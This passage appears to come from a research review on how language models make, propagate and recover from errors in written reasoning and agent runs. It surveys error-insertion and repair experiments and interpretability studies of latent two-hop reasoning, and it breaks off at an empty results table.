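Jiang and colleagues also grouped the errors into trees. Language models found the errors and linked each one to the earlier error that probably caused it, if there was one. An error with no such cause became the root of a new tree. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors per tree, while its later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors per tree.

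That is roughly 49 errors in a first solution, whereas Zhu and colleagues found only one invalid segment in many failed traces. The two studies used different models and counted errors differently. Jiang and colleagues count the consequences of an error as further errors, while Zhu and colleagues can accept a segment that follows correctly from a false one. Even so, an average of 6.9 separate root errors is hard to reconcile with the idea that most failures come from a single early mistake.

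Qwen3-8B also became less likely to fix an early error as the trace went on. Jiang and colleagues targeted errors from the first fifth of the trace by inserting hints that something was wrong. During the first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it made a superficial edit and continued with the same faulty reasoning 64.2% of the time, and left the error alone 31.1% of the time.

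### When late errors do more damage

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that late errors are more dangerous than early ones. They took correct solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K and inserted one error into each, by slightly changing a number or reversing an operation, such as turning a plus into a minus. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then continued each solution from the altered step.

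| Steps in solution | Step with the error | Steps left | Type of error | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Number | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Number | 29.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Number | 51.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Operation | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Operation | 56.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Operation | 44.0 |

They call this "late-stage fragility" and suggest that the model becomes committed to its line of reasoning. In their example, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. If the model miscalculates the quarter as 25, it corrects this to 30 and reaches the right total of 120. If it instead gets the last sum wrong, writing 90 + 30 = 115, it gives 115 as its answer.

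The table also fits a simpler explanation, that each remaining step is a chance to repair the error. In the four-step solutions, each extra step after the error roughly halved the damage. Reversing an operation in step 2 caused a drop of 44.0 points when that was the last step, but 17.9 when another step followed. The number of steps left seems to matter more than the number already written, although these two results come from different problems.

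The evidence has weaknesses. An earlier version of *ASCoT*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), inserted errors only into the last step of two-, three- and four-step solutions, so it could not compare early and late errors in solutions of equal length. That version reported a drop of 61.7 points when a number was changed in the last of four steps. The current version's main table gives 51.7 for the same condition, but its appendix still gives 61.7 and describes the drops from changed numbers as nearly uniform across positions.

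The damage also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through correct traces by Gemma-2-9B-IT. Across these positions, the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, they changed numbers or operations. Numerical changes in multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, so the difficulty of the task mattered more than the kind of alteration.

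### How both results can hold

Zhu and colleagues started with failed traces and looked back for the error. Zhang and colleagues started with an error and looked forward to see whether the trace failed. These measure different probabilities:

- P(early error | failure), the share of failures that began with an early error.
- P(failure | late error), the chance that a late error spoils the answer.

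Early errors can cause most failures even when each late error is more likely to spoil the answer. Suppose that, out of 100 traces, 40 have a single early error and 10 have a single late one. If 30% of the early errors and 80% of the late ones spoil the answer, they cause 12 and 8 failures respectively, so early errors account for 60% of the failures.

The damage an error does depends on the chance of repairing it in the steps that remain. If each later step repairs an error with probability r, the error survives m more steps with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. With r = 0.5, it survives two steps 25% of the time. With r = 0.01, it survives 50 steps about 61% of the time. A model that often corrects itself can therefore recover better in a short solution than a model that rarely does so in a very long one. The hint experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the repair rate may also fall within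 a trace.

An overseer with limited time has a good chance of finding the source of a failure in the opening steps, but errors in the last steps are the least likely to be repaired. ASCoT, the correction method Zhang and colleagues built on their result, gives late steps more weight in selecting what to recheck. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.9% with this weighting and 84.3% with equal weights. If a trusted answer is available, though, comparing it with the model's answer will already catch any late error that changes the result.

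## Inserting and repairing errors to see what they change

To find out how a step affects the outcome, researchers keep everything before it, change the step, let the model continue, and compare the final answers. They do this because an error's position doesn't show whether it caused the failure. A model that goes wrong at step 5 may have been unable to solve the problem anyway, or it may have recovered from that mistake and made another at step 20 that led to the wrong answer.

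The result is a difference between two continuation values. Let V(h) be the value after h, the problem and the trace so far, and Q(h, a) the value once someone has added step a. A repair is then worth

Q(h, correct step) − V(h).

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and derives a limit on how much a model's local mistakes can lower its success rate. At each step, e measures the difference between the model's and an ideal solver's probabilities for the next step, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no option in common). S is the difference in the chance of success between the best and the worst next step. The model's overall success rate can differ from the ideal solver's by at most the sum of S × e over all steps, averaged over the ideal solver's traces. Frequent mistakes at a step therefore have little effect if its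 best and worst options are almost equally likely to succeed. For example, if e is 0.5 and those options differ by 2 percentage points, the step adds at most 1 point to the limit.

Inserting an error into a correct trace shows how much harm the error does, and repairing an error in a failed trace shows how much removing it helps. The two results may differ because correct traces come mostly from problems that are easy for the model, and failed traces from hard ones.

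### Putting errors into correct solutions

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to a model's written reasoning to test whether the reasoning affects the answer. If the answer changes when the text changes, the model must be using the text. Later experiments keep the basic design but focus more on how well models handle the mistake.

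In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of correct solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K. Each model finished every solution twice, once from the intact opening and once from a corrupted one. They tested five kinds of corruption, using 100 problems for each.

| Corruption | Example | Accuracy from intact opening | Accuracy from corrupted opening | Largest drop for one model (points) |
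|---|---|---|---|---|
| False calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 |
| Changed unit | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4" | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 |
| Missing steps | Jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 |
| Irrelevant remarks | A comment on someone's favourite number | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 |

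False calculations lowered accuracy the most, mainly in small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 73% and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not drop. Each percentage point is a single problem, so the small differences between the strongest models mean little.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and receives 42 more, and the corrupted opening gives the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini propagated the error, halving 54 to answer 27. In another, Carmen has $7 less than $40, and the corrupted opening gives her $89. Gemini 3 Flash repaired the error, calling it a typo and using $33 to get the right answer. The second error is much easier to see, because subtracting 7 from 40 cannot give more than 40, so these examples aren't a fair comparison of the two models.

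Mistral Large also solved the Carmen problem. Given the opening with the false line, it first proposed to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then calculated $33 without mentioning the $89. Given the intact opening, it just added up the amounts. The false line evidently changed what the model did, although the model never identified the error in its continuation.

An inserted error can also change the answer without propagating. One problem asks how many squats someone will do after adding 5 a day, and the correct answer is 45. When the opening also said that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B ignored the equation but misread the question. It treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5, and answered 60. Aravindan and Kejriwal attribute most of the losses from false authorities to such misreadings. But there was only one continuation from each opening,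 so chance could explain any individual case.

The result for units is harder to interpret. Changing 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds doesn't change the quantity, and many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer, so some of the 8.6-point drop may come from correct quantities in an unexpected unit. The solutions were also short, at 3 to 10 steps, and the models were continuing solutions they hadn't written.

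### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted traces that the models had written themselves. They took nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and kept only problems that all nine had solved: 600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each trace about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes:

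- Two changes were meant to be harmless. Another model either wrote the next step or paraphrased the whole trace so far.
- Two added noise, in the form of random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were meant to mislead. They added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain of thought about something else.

The original model then generated eight continuations of each altered trace. The main measure is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

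Most models scored close to 100% after most of the changes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The strongest two, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between those steps.

Early changes did more harm than late ones. The ASCoT experiments found the opposite on short solutions, where a late error left little room for repair. A long trace that is 90% complete often already contains the answer, and the model can still write as much as it needs to after the interruption.

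These results probably overstate how well the models handle errors in general. The selection removed every problem that any of the nine models had failed, and Jia and Mu found that altered steps do far more harm on tasks that are hard for the model. Some of the inserted errors may also not be errors. In the example von Recum and colleagues print, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step correctly gives the new number as 500 plus the original and equates this to 12 less than nine times the original.

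The models often reacted to an interruption by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that later succeeded.

Paraphrasing, one of the supposedly harmless changes, caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in under 8% of sentences. The traces also became shorter in seven of the nine models. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of recovery. A paraphrase also changes other features of the text, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of doubt.

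They tested the idea more directly on the logic problems by adding "Wait" after each change. This improved results by 7 to 21 points, depending on the position, when the model had been diverted to an unrelated topic. After a wrong step, it added less than 1 point at every position, but most models were already recovering so well that they had little room to improve.

The ability of the model that continues the trace matters much more than which model wrote the opening. When QwQ-32B took over an altered trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it met the five-out-of-eight standard on 97.1% of problems. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it met the standard on 67.1%, only slightly more than the 65.3% it reached with its own traces. One model can therefore recover from an error that would make another fail, even when the error is in the same place.

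### What an unchanged answer can mean

When an inserted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have repaired the error, or the answer may never have depended on the altered step. In the calendar problem from the start of this report, changing 182 to 128 in the list of divisors at step 4 would probably leave the answer at 6, because step 3 has already determined the count. A model may also have reached its answer internally before it wrote the step.

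Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the continuation sometimes can. Gemini 3 Flash's continuation mentioned the false $89 and replaced it, which is good evidence of repair. A continuation that calculates the right value without mentioning the false one is ambiguous, since the model may have rejected the false line or ignored it.

Deleting steps does not settle whether a model needs them either, because the model may write them out again. The models in the *Fragile Thoughts* tests lost only 2.2 points on average when steps were missing, but in one of the published examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the prompt for an immediate answer by writing out the missing calculations. It could do without the particular text that Aravindan and Kejriwal had removed, but it still did the calculations in writing.

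A changed answer is easier to interpret. A single false equation lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 25 points, so the written reasoning does influence the model's answers. Liao and colleagues' altered openings had the same effect, as did Jia and Mu's altered steps, especially on hard tasks. We would expect this if models have to rely on the written text for long calculations. It also means that an overseer cannot take a stable answer on an easy problem as evidence that the model checks its own work.

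### A one-word repair in graph search

Repair experiments start from errors that models make on their own. To locate those errors exactly, Li and colleagues built a planning puzzle in which a program can check every line the model writes. The model receives an inventory of resources, a goal and some rules for converting one resource into another. It writes out a search through the possible inventories, then a final plan.

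Suppose the model starts with one unit each of A, B and C and needs one G. It can turn A and B into D, then combine D with C to make G. It can also turn D into E and combine E with C, which leads to the same inventory. The model must mark each inventory as new or duplicate. If it marks the second arrival at G as new, its record of the search is wrong, but the plan of making D and combining it with C still works.

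Li and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on these searches. They replayed 24,000 responses to find the first error in each. Of the 5,318 first errors, 92% were on a line where the model had to label an inventory as new or duplicate. In most of those cases, the model had applied the right rule and only reversed the label.

The repair experiment used 767 cases with such a reversed label. In each case, the model restarted just before its first error and generated four continuations under each of three conditions.

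| Help at the first error | Valid search and working plan | Working plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 87.1% |
| The word for "new" or "duplicate" | 44.5% | 87.7% |
| The whole correct line | 45.4% | 87.7% |

Supplying one word raised the share of fully valid traces by 28 points, almost as much as supplying the whole line, but had no clear effect on the final plans. Without help, 2,166 of the 2,673 working plans followed an invalid search. A check of the plans alone would have accepted all 2,166 and shown no benefit from the repair.

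How much the first error matters therefore depends on what counts as success. The contrast is unusually sharp in this puzzle because there are often several routes to the goal, and a bookkeeping mistake need not block any of them. In a calculation where every step needs the previous result, repairing the step and repairing the answer should be more closely linked. Even with the correct line supplied, more than half of the continuations failed to produce a fully valid trace, usually because of a later mistake in the search.

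### Repairing failed traces on science and expert questions

Li and colleagues then tried repairing errors in ordinary written reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made four attempts at each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and at 100 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. GPT-6 Astra read the failed traces without seeing the reference answers. It marked 3,197 errors and wrote a minimal correction wherever it could.

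For each error, the researchers discarded the trace from that point on. The model then continued from the cut twice, once without the correction and once with it added. They excluded 698 corrections that gave away the final answer and 21 other cases, which left 2,478 pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Correct without the repair | Correct with the repair | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 406 | 13.5% | 28.3% | 14.78 |
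| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,072 | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.64 |
| Both | 2,478 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 3.79 |

The column without the repair is essential because all of these traces had originally failed, so a before-and-after comparison on GPQA Diamond would make the repairs look responsible for the whole rise from 0% to 28.3%. Nearly half of that rise comes from giving the model another try from the same point. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with new continuations from the last valid segment had no repaired condition for comparison.

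Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the models' general ability. Both models solve about 90% of GPQA Diamond, so they can often finish a solution after an error is repaired. They solve only 25% to 35% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so they are likely to run into another obstacle after the repair. A repair that leaves the answer wrong may therefore have removed a real error when the trace had more than one.

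Most of the errors seem to have been slips rather than gaps in knowledge. Another model turned each error into a short question that could be answered without the rest of the trace, and the original model tried each question four times. For 84% of the errors, it failed at most once. Repairing these errors added 3.6 points and repairing the rest added 4.9, so failure on the isolated question is a poor predictor of how much a repair will help.

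### Which error to repair first

A failed trace can contain many marked errors. Li and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a single error to repair, using 329 failed traces. Repairing the earliest eligible error led to a correct answer in 18.2% of traces. The rate was 15.2% when they repaired the error whose question the model failed most often when asked in isolation, and 11.3% when they chose an error at random. Repairing the earliest error had the highest success rate on both benchmarks.

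Choosing the earliest error has a fairly large advantage over choosing at random, but its advantage over the question-based rule is uncertain. The 3.0-point difference between these two rules has a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 points in favour of the earliest error to 0.3 points against it. The two rules chose different errors in only 135 traces, because the question-based rule broke ties by taking the earliest error.

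The earliest error was also a better place to restart, whether or not it was repaired. On the 326 traces with complete data, the models succeeded without a repair 10.1% of the time from the earlier cut and 6.8% of the time from the cut chosen by the question-based rule. Repairing the error raised the success rate by 0.6 points more under the question-based rule, a difference well within chance. The results support going back to the earliest error, but they do not show that correcting it helps more than correcting a later one. Much of the benefit of restarting earlier may come from discarding more of a bad trace.

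The quality of the repairs is another weakness. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, audited 48 of the 3,197 marked errors, confirmed 42, and accepted the repairs for 33 of those 42. For Qwen3.8-27B on GPQA Diamond, which had some of the largest gains, it accepted only 6 of 11 repairs. A correction may also add helpful information beyond the step it is meant to fix. The 2,478 pairs come from only 93 problems, 20 of them from GPQA Diamond, and each condition had one continuation per error. The evidence supports the average gain reasonably well, but not the value of any individual repair.

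### How the chance of recovery falls along a trace

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, measured where a failing trace becomes hard to save. They took Qwen3-4B's failed traces on AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from every cut.

In the traces Jeon and colleagues show, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. This pattern looks more like the result of a single decisive step than the low, fluctuating success rates in the earlier experiment, which made a model answer immediately at each cut. Jeon and colleagues let the model keep reasoning, so a trace could have a high success rate even when it was still far from an answer.

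Part of the drop may come from the token limit. In this setup, the kept part of the trace and the new continuation share the original limit, so a later cut leaves the model fewer tokens in which to recover.

Jeon and colleagues also tried to redirect the model at these cuts. Adding "Wait", "Hmm", a full instruction or the unrelated word "turtle" to the model's own text barely changed the success rate. The same texts worked much better as a new user message. Jeon and colleagues used this result to build a correction method, UPTURN, in which one small classifier flags likely failures and another chooses where to cut. UPTURN then adds the user message "Resolve this concisely."

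With 16 attempts and up to 16 corrections per problem, UPTURN averaged 55.3% across four models and six maths benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for 32 ordinary attempts. It beat the best rival correction method by 16.2 points, but by only 4.9 points when the token limit doubled, so much of its advantage seems to come from getting the model to finish within the limit. The learned cuts did better than random cuts or a restart from the beginning, which suggests that the kept part of a failed trace has some value.

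### Training a model to recover

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, can improve recovery from errors even when the reward depends only on the final answer. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B this way on competition maths and tested it on 193 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for one altered digit in the last step.

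Before training, the model reached the right answer from 8.8% of the altered versions. After 100 training steps, it did so from between 42.9% and 52.6% of them across three training runs. Training also made the model's answers longer, which could have caused the improvement by giving it more chances to detect the error. But when Lin and colleagues lengthened the original model's answers by adjusting its weights directly, it reached the right answer from at most 17.9% of the altered versions.

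The trained model was also better at maths in general, so some increase was to be expected. The gap between its success from intact and altered openings is a better test. In two runs, this gap was 18 and 22 points smaller than in the best version with lengthened answers. The model had therefore become less sensitive to the error as well as better at maths.

Lin and colleagues checked whether the model was ignoring the damaged opening and starting again. Only 0.9% to 3.3% of successful recoveries contained an explicit restart, and about half referred to the altered digit within the first 500 characters. These figures are stronger evidence of repair than an unchanged answer alone. Among continuations with no phrase announcing a correction, success also rose from 7.8% to between 40.1% and 46.1% in the two runs they checked, so a monitor that searched for words such as "wait" would miss many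 of these repairs.

The results come from one very small model and one kind of error, but they suggest that a model rewarded for its final answers may learn to tolerate and repair mistakes without learning to avoid them. A step checker that stops at the first error would give the model no credit for the repair.

### Recovery in agents

When an agent works through a computer, the screen or website may also show it that something went wrong. In one recorded run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that.

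Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help, usually within two or three steps. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised its mistake.

Among the 727 runs that contained an error, completion depended strongly on whether the agent recovered from all of them:

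| Errors the agent recovered from | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Duan and colleagues think that recovery helps agents finish, which is plausible, but they observed these runs without changing them. Easier tasks and stronger models would produce both more recoveries and more completed tasks. The grouping also makes partial recovery look worse, because a run needs at least two errors to fall into the "some" group, while a run with a single error must fall into one of the others. The similar rates for "some" and "none" therefore don't show that partial recovery is worthless. The 20.6% also shows that agents can finish a task with every marked error unresolved.

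The same caution applies to their finding about repeated mistakes. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The agent may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easy to recover from each time.

Since agents fix about half of their errors unaided, intervening after every error would waste effort and could interrupt a recovery. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, from the task and up to five recent steps, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the agent's underlying model, the system flagged 59% to 75% of the errors that would remain unresolved, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test whether intervening after those warnings would help the agents complete more tasks.

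## Two-hop questions: when the intermediate step is never written down

The experiments so far changed or repaired steps that a model had written, but a model can also answer without writing any. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to find the performer, John Lennon, before it can find his spouse, Yoko Ono. If it answers immediately, both hops take place inside the network, and a checker sees only the question and the answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and they call John Lennon the bridge entity because he links the two hops.

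Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that models sometimes answer two-hop questions through a bridge entity they never write down. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, then collected hundreds of cases in which a model got each hop right when asked separately but failed the combined question. The fault could be in either hop or in the connection between them, and the text does not show which.

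### Layers, hidden states and patching

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list up through its layers. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 32 of them. The list as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds two things to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the top layer, the hidden state of the prompt's last token determines the next word.

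Attention covers only the current token and earlier ones, so the hidden states at "Imagine" can't depend on words that come after it. A result from a higher layer can get back to the lower layers only through a written token. If a network identifies John Lennon at layer 20 without writing his name, it can't use a fact about him that only layer 10 can supply.

Activation patching is the internal equivalent of changing a written step. A researcher records a hidden state, pastes it over another one and lets the network finish its computation. If the answer changes, this shows that the patched state can affect the output.

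Researchers at Anthropic used a related method in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the computation and found internal features representing Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital. The trace also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the answer did not depend only on the two hops.

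### Where each hop happens

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models. They first removed questions a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered Yoko Ono to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

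To detect the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, a method that makes a model describe one of its own hidden states in words. They took the hidden state at the end of "Imagine" and substituted it for the state at "x" in a second prompt, which gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with "x". The model then generated three continuations, and if any of them named John Lennon, the researchers counted him as present in the original state. The team that introduced Patchscopes had already used patching to improve answers to multi-hop questions.

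The bridge entity was readable at some layer in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. It usually appeared in the early layers. The final answer became readable later, at the last token of the prompt. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token, seven layers at a time. Combined with other measurements, this showed that important information moved between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers.

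The next table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable. Its last two columns give the results of back-patching, which Biran and colleagues devised to test why the failures occurred.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers | Rescued by patching at "Imagine" | Rescued by patching at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
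| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

### Back-patching and the "too late" explanation

Back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then runs the rest of the network again. The earlier layers can then use a result that was first computed in later layers. Depending on the model and the token, 32% to 66% of the wrong answers became right for at least one choice of layers.

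Biran and colleagues infer that the first hop can finish too late. By the time the network has identified John Lennon, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse, or may be unable to retrieve it. On this account, back-patching helps because it returns the result to earlier layers that can retrieve the fact. This would also explain why patches into the highest layers at "Imagine" never worked in Llama 2 13B, since too few layers would remain to finish the computation.

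The rates are a less reliable measure of how many failures have this cause. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one of them counts as a rescue. Some patches may have disturbed the computation and produced the right name by chance. No one can yet pick the right pair in advance, so Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions. They expect written reasoning to work far better.

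The timing evidence is mixed too. Biran and colleagues say that the bridge entity generally appears later when the answer is wrong. On average, it does in four of the six models, though in one of them, Llama 2 7B, the delay is only 0.2 layers. In the other two models, it appears slightly earlier when the answer is wrong. These averages also leave out every case in which Patchscopes did not detect the bridge entity at all.

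### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, looked at which wrong answers models prefer. They used a different word order for the questions, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, the bridge entity is Maria, and a model that skipped "mother" would name Mozart's wife, Constanze. On 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B preferred the correct answer 52.3% of the time, the bridge entity 42.4% and the answer that skips a hop 5.3%.

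The word order matters because the network processes "Mozart's mother" before it reaches "spouse". Its hidden states up to that point are identical to those for the one-hop question "Mozart's mother is", and the upper layers at "mother" are already preparing to output Maria. The last token then draws on those layers. In the failed cases, this happened around layer 28 (the layers are numbered 0 to 31), which left few layers to look up Maria's spouse. The network raised the probability of Leopold, but it raised that of Maria more.

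Yu and colleagues say that this partly agrees with the "too late" explanation. In their account, however, the second fact does become active, but an overly strong bridge entity outweighs it.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer read the hidden states of higher layers at any position in the prompt. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% after training with back attention at layer 6, and three other models made similar gains. In the Mozart example, the trained connection carried the states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" down to layer 6 at the last token. The study compared each model before and after the change, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

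### Evidence against a strict order of hops

Both explanations assume that the network finds the bridge entity first and then uses it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on two-, three- and four-hop questions. It also used Patchscopes, on Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J-6B, and kept only questions on which the model got both the whole chain and each hop on its own right.

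In Llama 3, the bridge entity in two-hop questions appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. In four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The order varied a lot between individual questions. When both entities were readable, the final answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

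Liu and colleagues therefore propose that the network recalls many related facts at once, with different probabilities, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the answer. In a simplified form for two hops, which leaves out other possible routes, the probability of the right answer is

P(Ono) = P(chain) × P(Lennon | Imagine, performer) × P(Ono | Lennon, spouse) + P(direct) × P(Ono | direct)

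Here P(chain) and P(direct) are the weights of the step-by-step route and of direct recall from the wording of the question. In an invented example, the chain has a weight of 0.7 and its two hops succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, while direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability of a right answer is then (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.504 + 0.150, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of the right answers would come from direct recall, without the intermediate step of identifying John Lennon.

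Under this account, back-patching would correct answers because pasting a state from a deep layer into a shallow one makes early recall of the final answer more likely. The correction would not depend on the first hop having finished late.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came before the final answer on average, even with four hops. Patchscopes also produces noisy text from shallow layers, and a common answer, such as a country, may appear in it by chance. After the strictest filtering of whole-dataset outputs, Llama 3's four-hop reversal shrank to less than 0.2 layers. The selection rule also did not remove shortcut questions, which Biran and colleagues had removed, so some early answers may come from questions the model could answer without the chain.

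### What separates the explanations

Back-patching can't settle the dispute, because it should help under all three accounts. The wrong answers are more informative, because a model with an overly strong bridge entity should give that entity as its answer, while one that merely runs out of layers could give many kinds of wrong answer. The bridge entity was the answer in 42.4% of the cases Yu and colleagues examined. Liu and colleagues' failed cases are compatible with this, since the final answer was often no more readable than the bridge entities, even in the deeper layers. However, Yu and colleagues compared only three candidate answers and used the word order that favours this mistake.

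The cases in which the answer appears before the intermediate entity are evidence against a strict sequence, but an entity that can be read from the hidden states may not affect the output. Liu and colleagues tested influence more directly by replacing hidden states with versions from a run in which they had added noise to the question's subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject did. In Llama 3, replacing those last-token states had much less effect than replacing states at the subject. Llama 3, the stronger model, therefore seems to depend more on a route that starts from the subject, as the step-by-step explanation would predict.

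A small model trained from scratch gives a cleaner test of whether the later layers can do the second hop at all. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an 8-layer transformer a set of invented facts. The training data contained every single fact, but only some of the facts appeared in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one of these. On other two-hop questions, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

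In this model, the bridge entity was in place by layer 5, and the failures arose in the layers above. On single-fact questions, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up a fact from a hidden state. When Zhang and colleagues trained them to do that, performance on the failing cases improved substantially. The researchers also made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so that the same layers ran twice. This looped model succeeded on every type of two-hop question.

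These results support Biran and colleagues' idea that later layers may lack an ability that earlier ones have, but in this model the second hop could fail even when the first was not late. Large models may behave differently, since most real facts appear in many contexts in their training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models failed to combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could succeed when one was a real fact.

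I don't think this evidence points to a single cause, and the explanations overlap. When the first hop happens late, fewer layers remain in which the correct answer can overtake the bridge entity.

### How far current models get without writing

The open models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) indicates how hard two-hop questions are for models of that scale after ordinary training. Every model it tested scored at least 99.1% on a one-hop question about a birth year. On a two-hop version, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most models were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage.

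Leading models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers to make guessing and memorised shortcuts less useful.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
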